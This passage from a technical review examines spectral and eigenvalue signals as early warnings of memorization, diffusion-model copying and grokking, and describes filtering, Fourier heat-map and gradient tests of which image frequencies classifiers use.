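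The epoch when the high-frequency score peaked had a correlation of 0.88 with the epoch when the test error peaked, and 0.92 with the epoch when the networks were fitting the wrong labels fastest. These figures come from five runs each of six combinations of network and dataset, at 10% and 20% label noise. Both pool three datasets that networks may learn at different speeds, which could account for part of the correlation. The search rule also waited 30 epochs before accepting a peak, so an engineer would learn of it late.

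A developer wants to know when the test error is at its lowest, just before overfitting begins. A warning at the peak of the test error comes too late, because by then the network has done most of its memorizing and further training will lower the error. Zhang, Xiong and Wu found no direct connection between the spectral peak and the epoch with the lowest test error.

An alarm with a fixed threshold for high frequencies would go off during memorization and then stop. A developer who checks only the finished network could find few high frequencies even if the network still reproduces the wrong labels it was trained on. The threshold would also have to differ between designs, because late in training the ResNets were more biased towards low frequencies than the VGG networks were.

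### Better classifiers can have higher frequencies

The CIFAR-10 results of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues show the opposite problem, false alarms. The gap they found between the two kinds of path widened with each of five changes that improved accuracy: longer training, better architectures, more training images, data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier network of the same design. The learned functions also had higher frequencies overall, so a threshold on overall frequency would tend to flag the more accurate network.

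A test of Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images, suggests that the pattern follows accuracy and not just the amount of intervention. Mild blending widened the gap and raised accuracy, while strong blending reduced both.

Rising frequency along paths within a class is a less reliable warning on ImageNet, because it does not always go against the usual trend. During normal training, the frequency within classes fell for ResNets but sometimes rose for CoAtNets, which combine convolution with the attention mechanism that language models use. A ResNet also showed higher frequencies within classes whose pictures vary more, so a high value could mean that the network has memorized exceptions, or only that the class contains very different-looking things. The study compared frequencies with test accuracy and not with memorization, so whether a rise within a class reveals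 memorized labels remains to be tested.

### When diffusion models start to copy

The newest evidence comes from diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives an image with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Memorization here means producing near-copies of training images, which can expose private or copyrighted material.

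For a diffusion model, memorization is the best possible solution to the training task. Suppose that the training images are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The guess at the clean image behind a noisy input $u$ that minimises the training error is a weighted average of the training images:

$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k(u)\, x_k, \qquad w_k(u) \propto e^{-|u - x_k|^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

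When the noise is low, the nearest training image takes almost all the weight, and the model returns it.

A training set of two "images", the numbers −1 and 1, shows how memorization relates to function frequency. The formula becomes $D(u) = \tanh(u/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 1$ this is a gentle curve. At $\sigma = 0.1$ it is close to a step, since an input of 0.02 gives 0.96 and −0.02 gives −0.96. If the real data fill the whole range between −1 and 1, the correct output for 0.02 is about 0.02. To copy its training images, the model therefore has to learn a function that switches abruptly between them, and spectral bias should delay this.

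Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the delay between the point where image quality peaks and the point where copying begins. They trained a network with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which was much later for the larger training sets.

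With 1,024 training images, the model would start copying after about 307,000 steps, three times as many as it needs to generate good pictures. With 16,384 images, copying would start after about 4.9 million steps. The two times are equal at roughly 330 images, and with fewer images the model starts copying before its pictures are good. Doubling the network's width halved both times, so they were still equal at about the same number of images.

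Seeing each image less often does not fully explain why a larger dataset delays copying. In batches of 512, 300 steps per image in the dataset amounts to about 154,000 viewings of each image, whatever the dataset's size, so these runs could not rule out that explanation. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also trained with the whole dataset in every step, so that the number of viewings equals the number of steps. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, so models with more data had to see each image more often before they copied it.

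Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality with a much larger network of about 500 million weights. They trained it on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, the models with the smallest training sets produced only copies, while the model with the largest set produced 1% copies. When they stopped training the latter at the point where its error on held-out images began to diverge from its training error, it produced no copies and reached its best Fréchet Inception Distance, 5.4. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

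The rule also holds for text. Favero and colleagues trained a language diffusion model with about 165 million weights, which learns to fill in masked characters, on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia (16,384 to 262,144 characters in total). The time at which the model began to reproduce training text grew linearly with the number of passages, and its held-out error rose suddenly at that point. They also found linear growth when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

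Stopping early prevents copying but doesn't guarantee that the model has learned enough. Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar, where they could check every output against the rules. Learning all the rules took about 4,096 examples. A model trained on 16,384 examples produced valid new strings before it began to copy, but the strings from a model trained on 256 became valid only when they were copies.

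### The eigenvalues behind the two times

The theory for very wide networks explains why the second time grows with the dataset. As with regression, the model learns each pattern at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. At low noise, the noisy versions of each training image form a separate cluster that contains $1/n$ of the data. A correction that applies only inside one cluster gets only that share of the gradient. Favero and colleagues calculated that its eigenvalue is proportional to $\sigma^\nu/n$, where $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is (1 for ReLU networks). The time to learn it is therefore at least of order

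$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}.$$

The eigenvalues of patterns shared by all the images do not depend on $n$. Doubling the dataset therefore doubles the time until the model copies its training images, but does not change the time until it produces good ones. Small networks with one hidden layer matched the formula, including when their kernel could change during training.

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) computed all the eigenvalues for $n$ images of $d$ pixels with $m$ noisy versions of each, and found two groups. In the simplest case, the large eigenvalues are of order $nm/d$ and belong to general features of the data. The small ones are of order $m$ and belong to the differences between noisy versions of the same image. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes a time of order $nm/(d\lambda)$ to learn, or about 1 for the large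 eigenvalues and $n/d$ for the small ones.

The group of small eigenvalues exists only because the model is trained on many copies of each image, each with different noise. It disappears when there is only one version of each image, as in ordinary supervised learning, so a developer cannot expect to find the same gap in the kernel of an image classifier. The spectra here are eigenvalue spectra, not Fourier spectra, although the patterns with small eigenvalues are the ones that vary sharply around individual images.

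Urfin and colleagues then showed that the small eigenvalues control copying. Working with the kernel of a very wide convolutional network on CelebA, they kept only the $r$ largest eigenvalues. Good pictures appeared at about the same $r$ for every dataset size, while copying began at an $r$ proportional to the number of images. In an ordinary network trained on 256 images, they added a penalty that suppressed the patterns below the 256th eigenvalue. The network then produced no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its output was copies without the penalty. The penalty did not worsen the test error.

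However, the eigenvalues don't work as an alarm because they barely change when copying begins. Urfin and colleagues tracked them in the network without the penalty while the share of copies rose from 0 to 86%. The two groups of eigenvalues were already there before training started, with a gap near the 256th eigenvalue, and they kept their shape throughout. The spectrum can still be used to explain the delay and identify what to suppress.

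Developers can still forecast when copying will start, because the time it takes grows in proportion to the dataset. If a model starts to copy after 20,000 steps on 1,000 images, the same setup should start after about 200,000 steps on 10,000 images. The developer first has to measure the number of steps per image, because it varies widely. The large CIFAR-10 network had begun to copy by 16 steps per image, compared with about 300 for the small CelebA network. The two teams used different images, network sizes and optimizers. The measurement requires a trial run in which someone counts copies or tracks the held-out error, but it doesn't require a spectrum.

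### No single safe stopping time

In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the held-out error began to rise somewhat before the first copies of training examples appeared. Held-out error is therefore a natural early warning of memorization, and any spectral score would have to improve on it.

This warning may come too late where privacy matters. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, then compared the images that pairs of models produced from the same noise. The images grew more alike early in training, but well before the held-out error reached its minimum, they began to diverge, each towards its own model's training images. The share of outputs counted as copies by the usual test stayed below one in a thousand throughout. Favero and colleagues had run a similar comparison with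 two models, each trained on 2,048 faces, and saw nearly identical images until copying began. An average over many pairs is better evidence of a small drift than a single pair, though individual runs varied considerably.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the drift to spectral bias, the model's tendency to learn coarse features first. Coarse features are the same for any sample of faces, while finer ones depend increasingly on which faces are in the training set. But they found a similar bias in a simple formula that involves no training, so spectral bias cannot be the whole cause.

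In theory, held-out error can also rise long before a model starts copying its training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) solves the case of very wide networks with about as many training images as pixels. The model first learns the broad statistics of the data. Much later, it drives its training error to zero by adding narrow bumps to its learned function around the training images, and its held-out error rises. It still produces no copies, because the path from noise to a finished picture almost never passes through a bump. Copying starts only after a training time that grows faster than any power of the number of pixels. These idealised models can generate nothing more complex than a bell-shaped distribution, and real networks copy far sooner. The bumps still matter for measurement, because a spectrum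 sampled at typical new inputs would miss them completely.

Copying also begins in some regions of the data before others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that one model can produce both copies and new images. It copied isolated training images most. In their theory, the model copies in regions where the expected number of training images within a fixed distance is below one and generalises where there are many. Adding data therefore stops the copying in crowded regions first and of unusual images last.

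The timing of learning and memorization also differs between classes. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network and compared it with image generators trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Models tended to learn and memorize the more varied classes first, although a strong imbalance in class sizes could reverse the order. Stopping training before a model memorizes one class can therefore be too late to prevent it from memorizing another.

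## Forecasting delayed generalization from a training run

In grokking, a network fits its training set early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers (the design behind language models) trained on arithmetic. Because the jump happens at a definite training step, researchers can measure how long before it a warning signal appeared, which they can rarely do for faults in image classifiers.

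The standard task is addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. This delayed generalization, called grokking, did not occur without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or some similar restraint.

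Researchers have looked for three kinds of "spectral" signals in training runs with delayed generalization. A Fourier transform of the training loss shows how the loss oscillates over time. In networks trained on addition, a Fourier transform over the input numbers shows the structure of the network's solution. The third kind consists of eigenvalues of matrices built from weights or weight updates, which are not frequencies. None of these signals involves image frequency.

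### Oscillations in the training loss

Finding out whether a given combination of settings leads to grokking can take thousands of training steps. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a test that needs only the first 400. They had noticed that the loss tends to oscillate in networks that later generalise. One explanation they consider is that the error surface resembles a valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor, so that gradient descent bounces between the walls while moving slowly along the floor.

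They removed the slow trend from the loss curve $L(t)$ and measured the energy of the rest:

$$E = \int |\hat{L}(\omega)|^2 \, d\omega = \int L(t)^2 \, dt.$$

The two integrals are equal by Parseval's theorem, so the score is just the variance of the loss around its trend, regardless of which frequencies the variance comes from.

Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run, the network had memorized its training pairs by step 300 and generalized at about step 7,000. They plotted the energy for each combination beside the accuracy on held-out pairs after 10,000 steps and judged the two plots similar by eye, but gave no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. They also counted every network that generalized as grokking, whether or not it generalized late, so the energy may partly separate settings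 that train well from settings that don't.

High learning rates increased the oscillations but did not necessarily lead to grokking. Notsawo and colleagues note that the score could correlate with generalization in either direction, so a developer would have to calibrate it on earlier runs. Even then, it would indicate whether a network will generalize but not when.

### Waves inside the network

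Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds the angles. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers $k$. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, the next number up would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, these give the right answer a score of 5 and the next number up about −2.

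Here $k$ counts how many cycles the score completes as one input runs from 0 to 112, so it describes the function the network computes. But the order from low to high that matters in spectral bias has no meaning in this task, because the network receives each number as a separate symbol, and 5 is no closer to 6 than to 60. So a wave with $k=52$ is no harder to fit than one with $k=14$. A network shows that it has a general solution by using few frequencies, whether low or high.

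Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from this. Restricted loss is the error when only the five key frequencies are left in the output, so it falls as the network learns to add. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those five are removed. Removing them has little effect on a memorized solution, which is spread over many frequencies, but it makes the general solution fail.

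The network memorized the training data during the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution, and the test loss dropped. The general solution had been forming for up to 8,000 epochs before the test loss began to drop.

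A developer could not have used these measures as an early warning, because they depend on key frequencies identified from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, says researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tracked a measure that doesn't require the key frequencies, the Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly the weights are spread over all frequencies. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already falling. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also reports that weight decay makes the network sparser in frequency.

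*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) tested a measure that does not require knowing in advance which frequencies will dominate. It scores how widely hidden units share the same strongest frequency, with 0 roughly chance and 1 full agreement. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps.

The user still has to know how to order the numbers. For multiplication modulo a prime, the waves appear clearly only if the answers are listed in the order of successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list (counted from zero). In 59 of 60 networks trained on multiplication, the alarm went off earlier with this order than with the usual order or random ones. With the other orders, it often went off after grokking or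 not at all.

Even when the alarm came before grokking, it predicted its timing poorly. The average lead ranged from 1,960 steps for multiplication modulo 59 to 405 steps modulo 113, where 7 of the 20 alarms came at or after grokking. Across nine tasks, the rank correlation between alarm time and grokking time was only 0.18. In eight of the nine, the gap between the two times varied more from run to run than the grokking time itself, so always guessing the average grokking time would have been more accurate than adding the average lead to each alarm time.

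Sivasankar also found that a signal's lead over grokking proves little by itself. All 179 networks that grokked memorized their training pairs first, and on average memorization preceded grokking by longer than the alarm did. Anything that changes while a network memorizes will therefore appear to give advance warning. Sivasankar has withdrawn the claims, made in an earlier version of the paper, that agreement between units is a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of it.

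### Gaps between eigenvalues

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) computes the matrix of inner products between the 20 most recent weight updates. The matrix's eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much the weights have recently moved along each main direction. The paper uses the gap $\sigma_2 - \sigma_3$ as its signal.

Xu trained transformers on six operations modulo 97, with and without weight decay, three times each. In all 12 runs that grokked, the gap fell by a factor of 15 to 110. Only 1 of the 24 controls showed a comparable decline.

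The controls are weaker evidence than they appear, because eighteen of them had no weight decay and the gap may have reflected that difference. A developer would want to know which runs with weight decay will fail to grok. Only six controls were runs of this kind, and one of them showed the decline.

The calculation divides an early value of the gap by its value after grokking, so the result isn't available in advance. It also doesn't correct for the length of the updates. If every update became 6.3 times shorter without changing direction, the gap would shrink 40-fold, which is the average decline in the grokking runs. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports that changes in the gap preceded every grokking event, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. The two groups again differ in weight decay.

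Some spectral changes come before generalization on one task and after it on another. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracked the singular values, or stretch factors, of attention matrices in 12 runs on modular arithmetic. The two largest became nearly equal before test accuracy rose. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) repeated the analysis on Dyck, where the network tracks how many brackets are open, and SCAN, where it translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. On both tasks, the gap between the top two values was still small when the network generalized, and it kept widening long afterwards.

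A likely reason is that weight decay continues to act on a network that has already generalised. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) separated the updates along the dominant direction into the parts due to the training data and to weight decay. Before grokking, the data accounted for 88–98% of the movement on these two tasks. At grokking, weight decay accounted for 95–99.8%. When Xu switched off weight decay after grokking on Dyck, test accuracy stayed at 97%, so the network no longer needed weight decay to solve the task.

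Two signals other than eigenvalue gaps preceded grokking on Dyck and SCAN. The first, the commutator defect, measures how far apart a model's results are when it trains on two batches in one order and then, from the same starting point, in the opposite order. It jumped before grokking in all six runs, an average of 800 steps earlier on Dyck and 2,033 on SCAN. The second measures how much the order matters when two attention matrices are multiplied. It peaked before grokking in five runs and at the same checkpoint as grokking in the sixth.

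Xu reports no false positives among six controls, but supports this only by saying that none of them grokked. That was expected because they had no weight decay, and it doesn't show that the alarm was never triggered. The alarm requires the defect to rise tenfold and reach a minimum value. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked.

An early alarm didn't mean early grokking either. In two Dyck runs that differed only in their random seed, one network set off the alarm at step 1,000 and grokked at step 44,000. The other set it off at step 13,500 and grokked at step 29,000.

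### When to read the measurement

Many studies of grokking measure a network at the moment test accuracy rises and treat the result as a property of the finished solution. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audited this practice for effective rank, which measures how many directions a matrix really uses. If $p_i$ is the share of $\sigma_i^2$ in the sum of all squared singular values, then

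$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give 2, and a single nonzero one gives 1.

In small two-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle. Under two different limits on the size of the weights, the rank was nearly the same at grokking (46 and 48) but ended at about 42 and 12, respectively. In transformers, the rank at grokking was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

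The delay depends on the network's design. In one comparison, Truong added only layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a transformer, and the share of the compression complete by the time of grokking fell from 87% to 25%. An alarm whose threshold was taken from finished networks could therefore go off long after a network had generalised.

### Forecasts scored with false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an alarm on runs they had not used to set it. They recorded the probability the network gave to the right answer on 100 training examples, fitted a linear rule to the changes over a short window, and treated a poor fit as a sign of transition. In 17 such runs on modular addition, 5 of which grokked, the alarm's score ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time.

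It performed much worse as an alarm. It caught 4 of the 5 grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also went off in 6 of the 12 other runs. On another set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the runs that grokked.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) set stricter conditions. A forecaster could raise only one alarm per run, and its threshold had to keep false alarms at or below 5% on the runs used to choose the threshold. Howe then recorded predictions before testing them on new runs. The grokking part of the study used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. In some of these runs, changes to training shifted the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100.

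One spectral indicator, which needed no labels, had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed the confirmation test. It raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. Its success in validation had come largely from detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of grokking.

Forecasters that combined several signals did better on the digits, with a median lead of 10,400 steps (60% of the delay) and no false alarms of this kind. They failed when Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked generalization. In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster met the 5% limit, because some networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to generalize.

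Howe made calibrated forecasts of a different event, when small language models abruptly learn induction. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Before learning it, the models develop an attention head that looks at the previous token (a word or piece of a word). When this head appeared, Howe predicted a 300-step interval in which the model would learn induction, with a median lead of 975 steps. The intervals were right in 15 of 15 held-out runs, then in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs in two blind tests with new settings. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

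This alarm could also give false positives. Howe designed a language in which the previous token was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time removed those false alarms. With the right alarm for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. These forecasts depended on knowing which mechanism comes first, and they used no Fourier or eigenvalue spectrum.

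### From arithmetic to deployed networks

The grokking networks are tiny, with between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights in Xu's Dyck and SCAN experiments. Their tasks also have a known mathematical structure, so researchers know where to look for waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that Fourier analysis of modular addition assumes that waves suit the task. Even within modular arithmetic, Xu found no simple set of waves that described the main update directions for $x^2+y^2$. For photographs or language, nobody knows the right set in advance. Howe adds that developers of the largest models have only one run to learn from, and no matching runs in which the capability could not appear.

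These forecasts also predict an improvement. Before a network groks, its low test accuracy already shows that it generalizes poorly, and the signal is evidence that this may change. A classifier that relies on non-robust features has high test accuracy, and no jump in that accuracy marks when it became fragile. To test an early warning of that fragility, researchers would need to run adversarial attacks on the network at many checkpoints and check whether the signal changed before the network's robustness did.

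## Measuring which image frequencies a classifier uses

A developer can directly test which image frequencies a trained image classifier uses. Some measures remove frequencies from the test images, others add disturbances at chosen frequencies, and one calculates the effect of such disturbances from the network's gradients. All of these measures concern image frequency, not function frequency.

### What it means to use a frequency

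A classifier can "use" a band of frequencies in several senses. The band is sufficient if the classifier still labels images correctly when all other frequencies are removed. It is necessary if the classifier makes errors when the band is removed. The classifier is sensitive to the band if disturbing those frequencies changes its labels.

A strip of four pixels is enough to separate these properties. Measure brightness from mid-grey, so that zero means mid-grey, and build each strip from a uniform shift $b$ and an alternating pattern of strength $a$:

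$$x = (b+a,\; b-a,\; b+a,\; b-a).$$

The shift is the lowest image frequency and the alternating pattern is the highest. The table compares three classifiers. Each classifies a strip by whether its formula is positive or negative, and all three classify every undisturbed strip correctly. The disturbance randomly raises or lowers $a$ by 0.15.

| Formula and data | Only the alternating pattern kept | Alternating pattern removed | Alternating pattern disturbed |
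|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$, where both are 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| $ab$, where each is 0.1 or −0.1 and the class depends on whether their signs match | no answer | no answer | half wrong |
| $a+b$, where $b$ is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class and $a$ is always 0 | no answer | all correct | half wrong |

The alternating pattern is sufficient for the first classifier but not needed, because the shift carries the same information. The second classifier needs the pattern but also needs other information. For the third, the pattern is neither needed nor sufficient, since ordinary strips do not contain it, yet adding it still changes the answers. Something like the third case can easily occur with photographs, which have little power at the highest frequencies.

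### Filtering the test images

A filtering test requires a trained classifier and a labelled test set. The developer filters each image and measures the classifier's accuracy on the filtered images. This takes one pass through the test set per filter.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, applied two filters to CIFAR-10. One was a low-pass filter of radius 11, which keeps about 37% of the frequencies in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The other deleted each frequency with a probability of 10% and removed the same frequencies from every image. They chose the settings by eye so that the objects stayed recognisable. They trained networks on each version of the data and tested them on all the versions. The table gives the error rates for a 200-layer network.

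| Training images | Original test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline gap of 28 percentage points came from the network trained on randomly filtered images. The largest gap was 18 points for the ordinarily trained network and 20 for a 92-layer version, so depth made little difference. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the corresponding gaps were about 8 and 6 points.

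Testing a network on filtered images gives evidence about both the frequencies kept and those removed. The ordinary network classified 77% of the low-pass images correctly, so low frequencies were sufficient for most of them. Filtering lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points, which suggests that it needed the high frequencies for many of the others.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also tested the high frequencies alone. They split CIFAR-10 images at radius 12 and gave each part to a trained network. They show eight images for which the network recognised the original and the high-pass part but misclassified the low-pass part. To a person, the low-pass parts look almost like the originals and the high-pass parts are barely visible, though the team did not test human observers. Because the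 team selected these eight images, they show that a classifier can use detail that people can hardly see, but not how often this happens.

The same team tested an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a scene, on filtered images. Its mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on low-pass images and to 10.7% on high-pass ones. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector recognised some objects better after the low-pass filter. Removing high frequencies can therefore lower the average score even when those frequencies hurt detection in many cases.

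The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) tested a network with 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It scored 78.1% after a low-pass filter of radius 11, 24.9% at radius 7 and 18.6% at radius 5. Testing only at radius 11 would miss the steep drop at smaller radii. Averaging over classes can also hide a class that depends on a handful of frequencies, so finding one requires a class-by-class search.

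### Unfamiliar images and retraining

If a classifier was trained only on ordinary photographs, its errors on filtered ones could come from the missing frequencies or from the unfamiliar appearance of what remains, including the ripples that a sharp cutoff leaves around edges. A filtering test alone cannot separate these two causes.

Retraining on filtered images removes the effect of their unfamiliarity. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, the network trained on low-pass images misclassified 7.1% of low-pass test images, while the ordinary network misclassified 23.4% of them. The retrained network's error was only about two points above the ordinary network's 5.2% on the original images. The filter therefore left most of the information needed for classification, but the ordinary network failed to use it.

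Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested models on ImageNet images passed through much harsher filters. Accuracy stayed above 30% on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour and above 50% on high-pass images that were nearly invisible, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Low and high frequencies therefore both contain a lot of information about the label.

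However, retraining produces a different network, so it is better evidence about the data than about the classifier that a developer wants to release. The 50% result shows that a network can learn to classify by high frequencies alone when it has nothing else to learn from, but a classifier trained on whole photographs may not use those frequencies.

The result also depends on which images the retrained network is tested on. Wang and colleagues trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored 62–77%, depending on the cutoff, and those trained on high frequencies scored 9–20%, where guessing gives 10%. Krishnamachari and colleagues used the same design and got about 33% for middle frequencies and 15% for high ones. These low scores do not contradict the ImageNet result. The original images contain strong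 low frequencies that were absent from the high-pass training set, so the test inputs are unfamiliar to the network, as filtered images are to a network trained on originals.

The training recipe also affects accuracy. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network classified about 94% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues' reached 75% with a filter that kept slightly more frequencies. Their ordinary networks also differed, scoring about 95% and 86% respectively, so the filter cannot explain the whole gap.

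Training on all the versions at once nearly closes the gap between test sets, as the last row of the table shows. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network what the objects are, and compare it to adversarial training, which protects against the attacks used in training but not against attacks in general. Training on filtered images also undermines the filtering test, because a good score may then reflect training on those particular filters.

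### Adding one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues also introduced the Fourier heat map, which leaves the image intact and adds a wave to it. For an image $X$ and a position $(i,j)$ in the grid of frequencies, the altered image is

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

The matrix $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave across the image, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. Its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and at the point directly opposite across the centre, which represents the same wave. $v$ sets the strength of the disturbance, and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. In the four-pixel example, $U = (½, −½, ½, −½)$ with $v = 0.3$ gives the disturbance of 0.15 used in the table.

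The developer adds this wave to many labelled images, disturbing each colour channel independently, and records the share of images that the classifier gets wrong as the value of one cell in a grid. Repeating this for every wave fills the grid. Low-frequency waves are at the centre and high-frequency waves are towards the edges. A cell's direction from the centre is the direction in which its wave runs.

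For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v = 4$ and 1,000 test images. This shifts a typical pixel by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 32 of 256 brightness levels. For ImageNet they used $v = 15.7$, which shifts a typical pixel by about 18 levels because the images are larger and the change is spread over more pixels. These waves are far stronger than typical adversarial changes, but the object remains recognisable.

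The map of an ordinarily trained classifier has a small patch of low error at the centre and high error almost everywhere else. On ImageNet, some of these waves cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and some stronger ones ($v = 24$) cut it below 10%. An attacker needs only one wave and no knowledge of the network's weights.

A classifier that relies on low frequencies could still produce the patch of low error at the centre of the map, because those frequencies may be too strong in the image for the added wave to disrupt. The power of a photograph falls roughly with the square of the frequency, as Jo and Bengio note, so a wave with ten cycles has about a hundredth of the power of a wave with one. Adding equal waves at both frequencies therefore causes about a hundred times as large a disturbance at ten cycles, relative to the image's own power at each frequency. In Yin and colleagues' retraining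 experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

The map requires only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a system whose weights are secret. Its main drawback is the number of classifications it needs. The team plotted a 63-by-63 grid for ImageNet, which contains 1,985 distinct waves because half the cells mirror the other half. Testing each wave on all 50,000 validation images takes about 99 million classifications, and the grid covers only the central 8% of the frequencies in a 224-by-224 image. On CIFAR-10, testing the whole grid on 1,000 images takes about half a million classifications.

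Single-wave tests also poorly predict how a network handles some real image corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog's structure depends on how its waves line up, which testing one wave at a time cannot capture.

### Transforming the gradient

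The effect of a very small wave can be calculated without adding it to the image. The input gradient $g$ is the rate at which the classifier's loss, its error on a labelled image, changes with each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes it. Krishnamachari and colleagues proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each wave, and they call this measure Fourier sensitivity.

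The proof requires a unitary transform, which preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. The discrete Fourier transform is unitary once its output is divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Write this transform as $F$ and its inverse as $F^*$, and let $z = Fx$ be the waves that make up image $x$. A small change $\delta z$ in the waves changes the image by $F^*\delta z$, so the loss changes by

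$$\delta L \approx \langle g,\, F^*\delta z\rangle = \langle Fg,\, \delta z\rangle.$$

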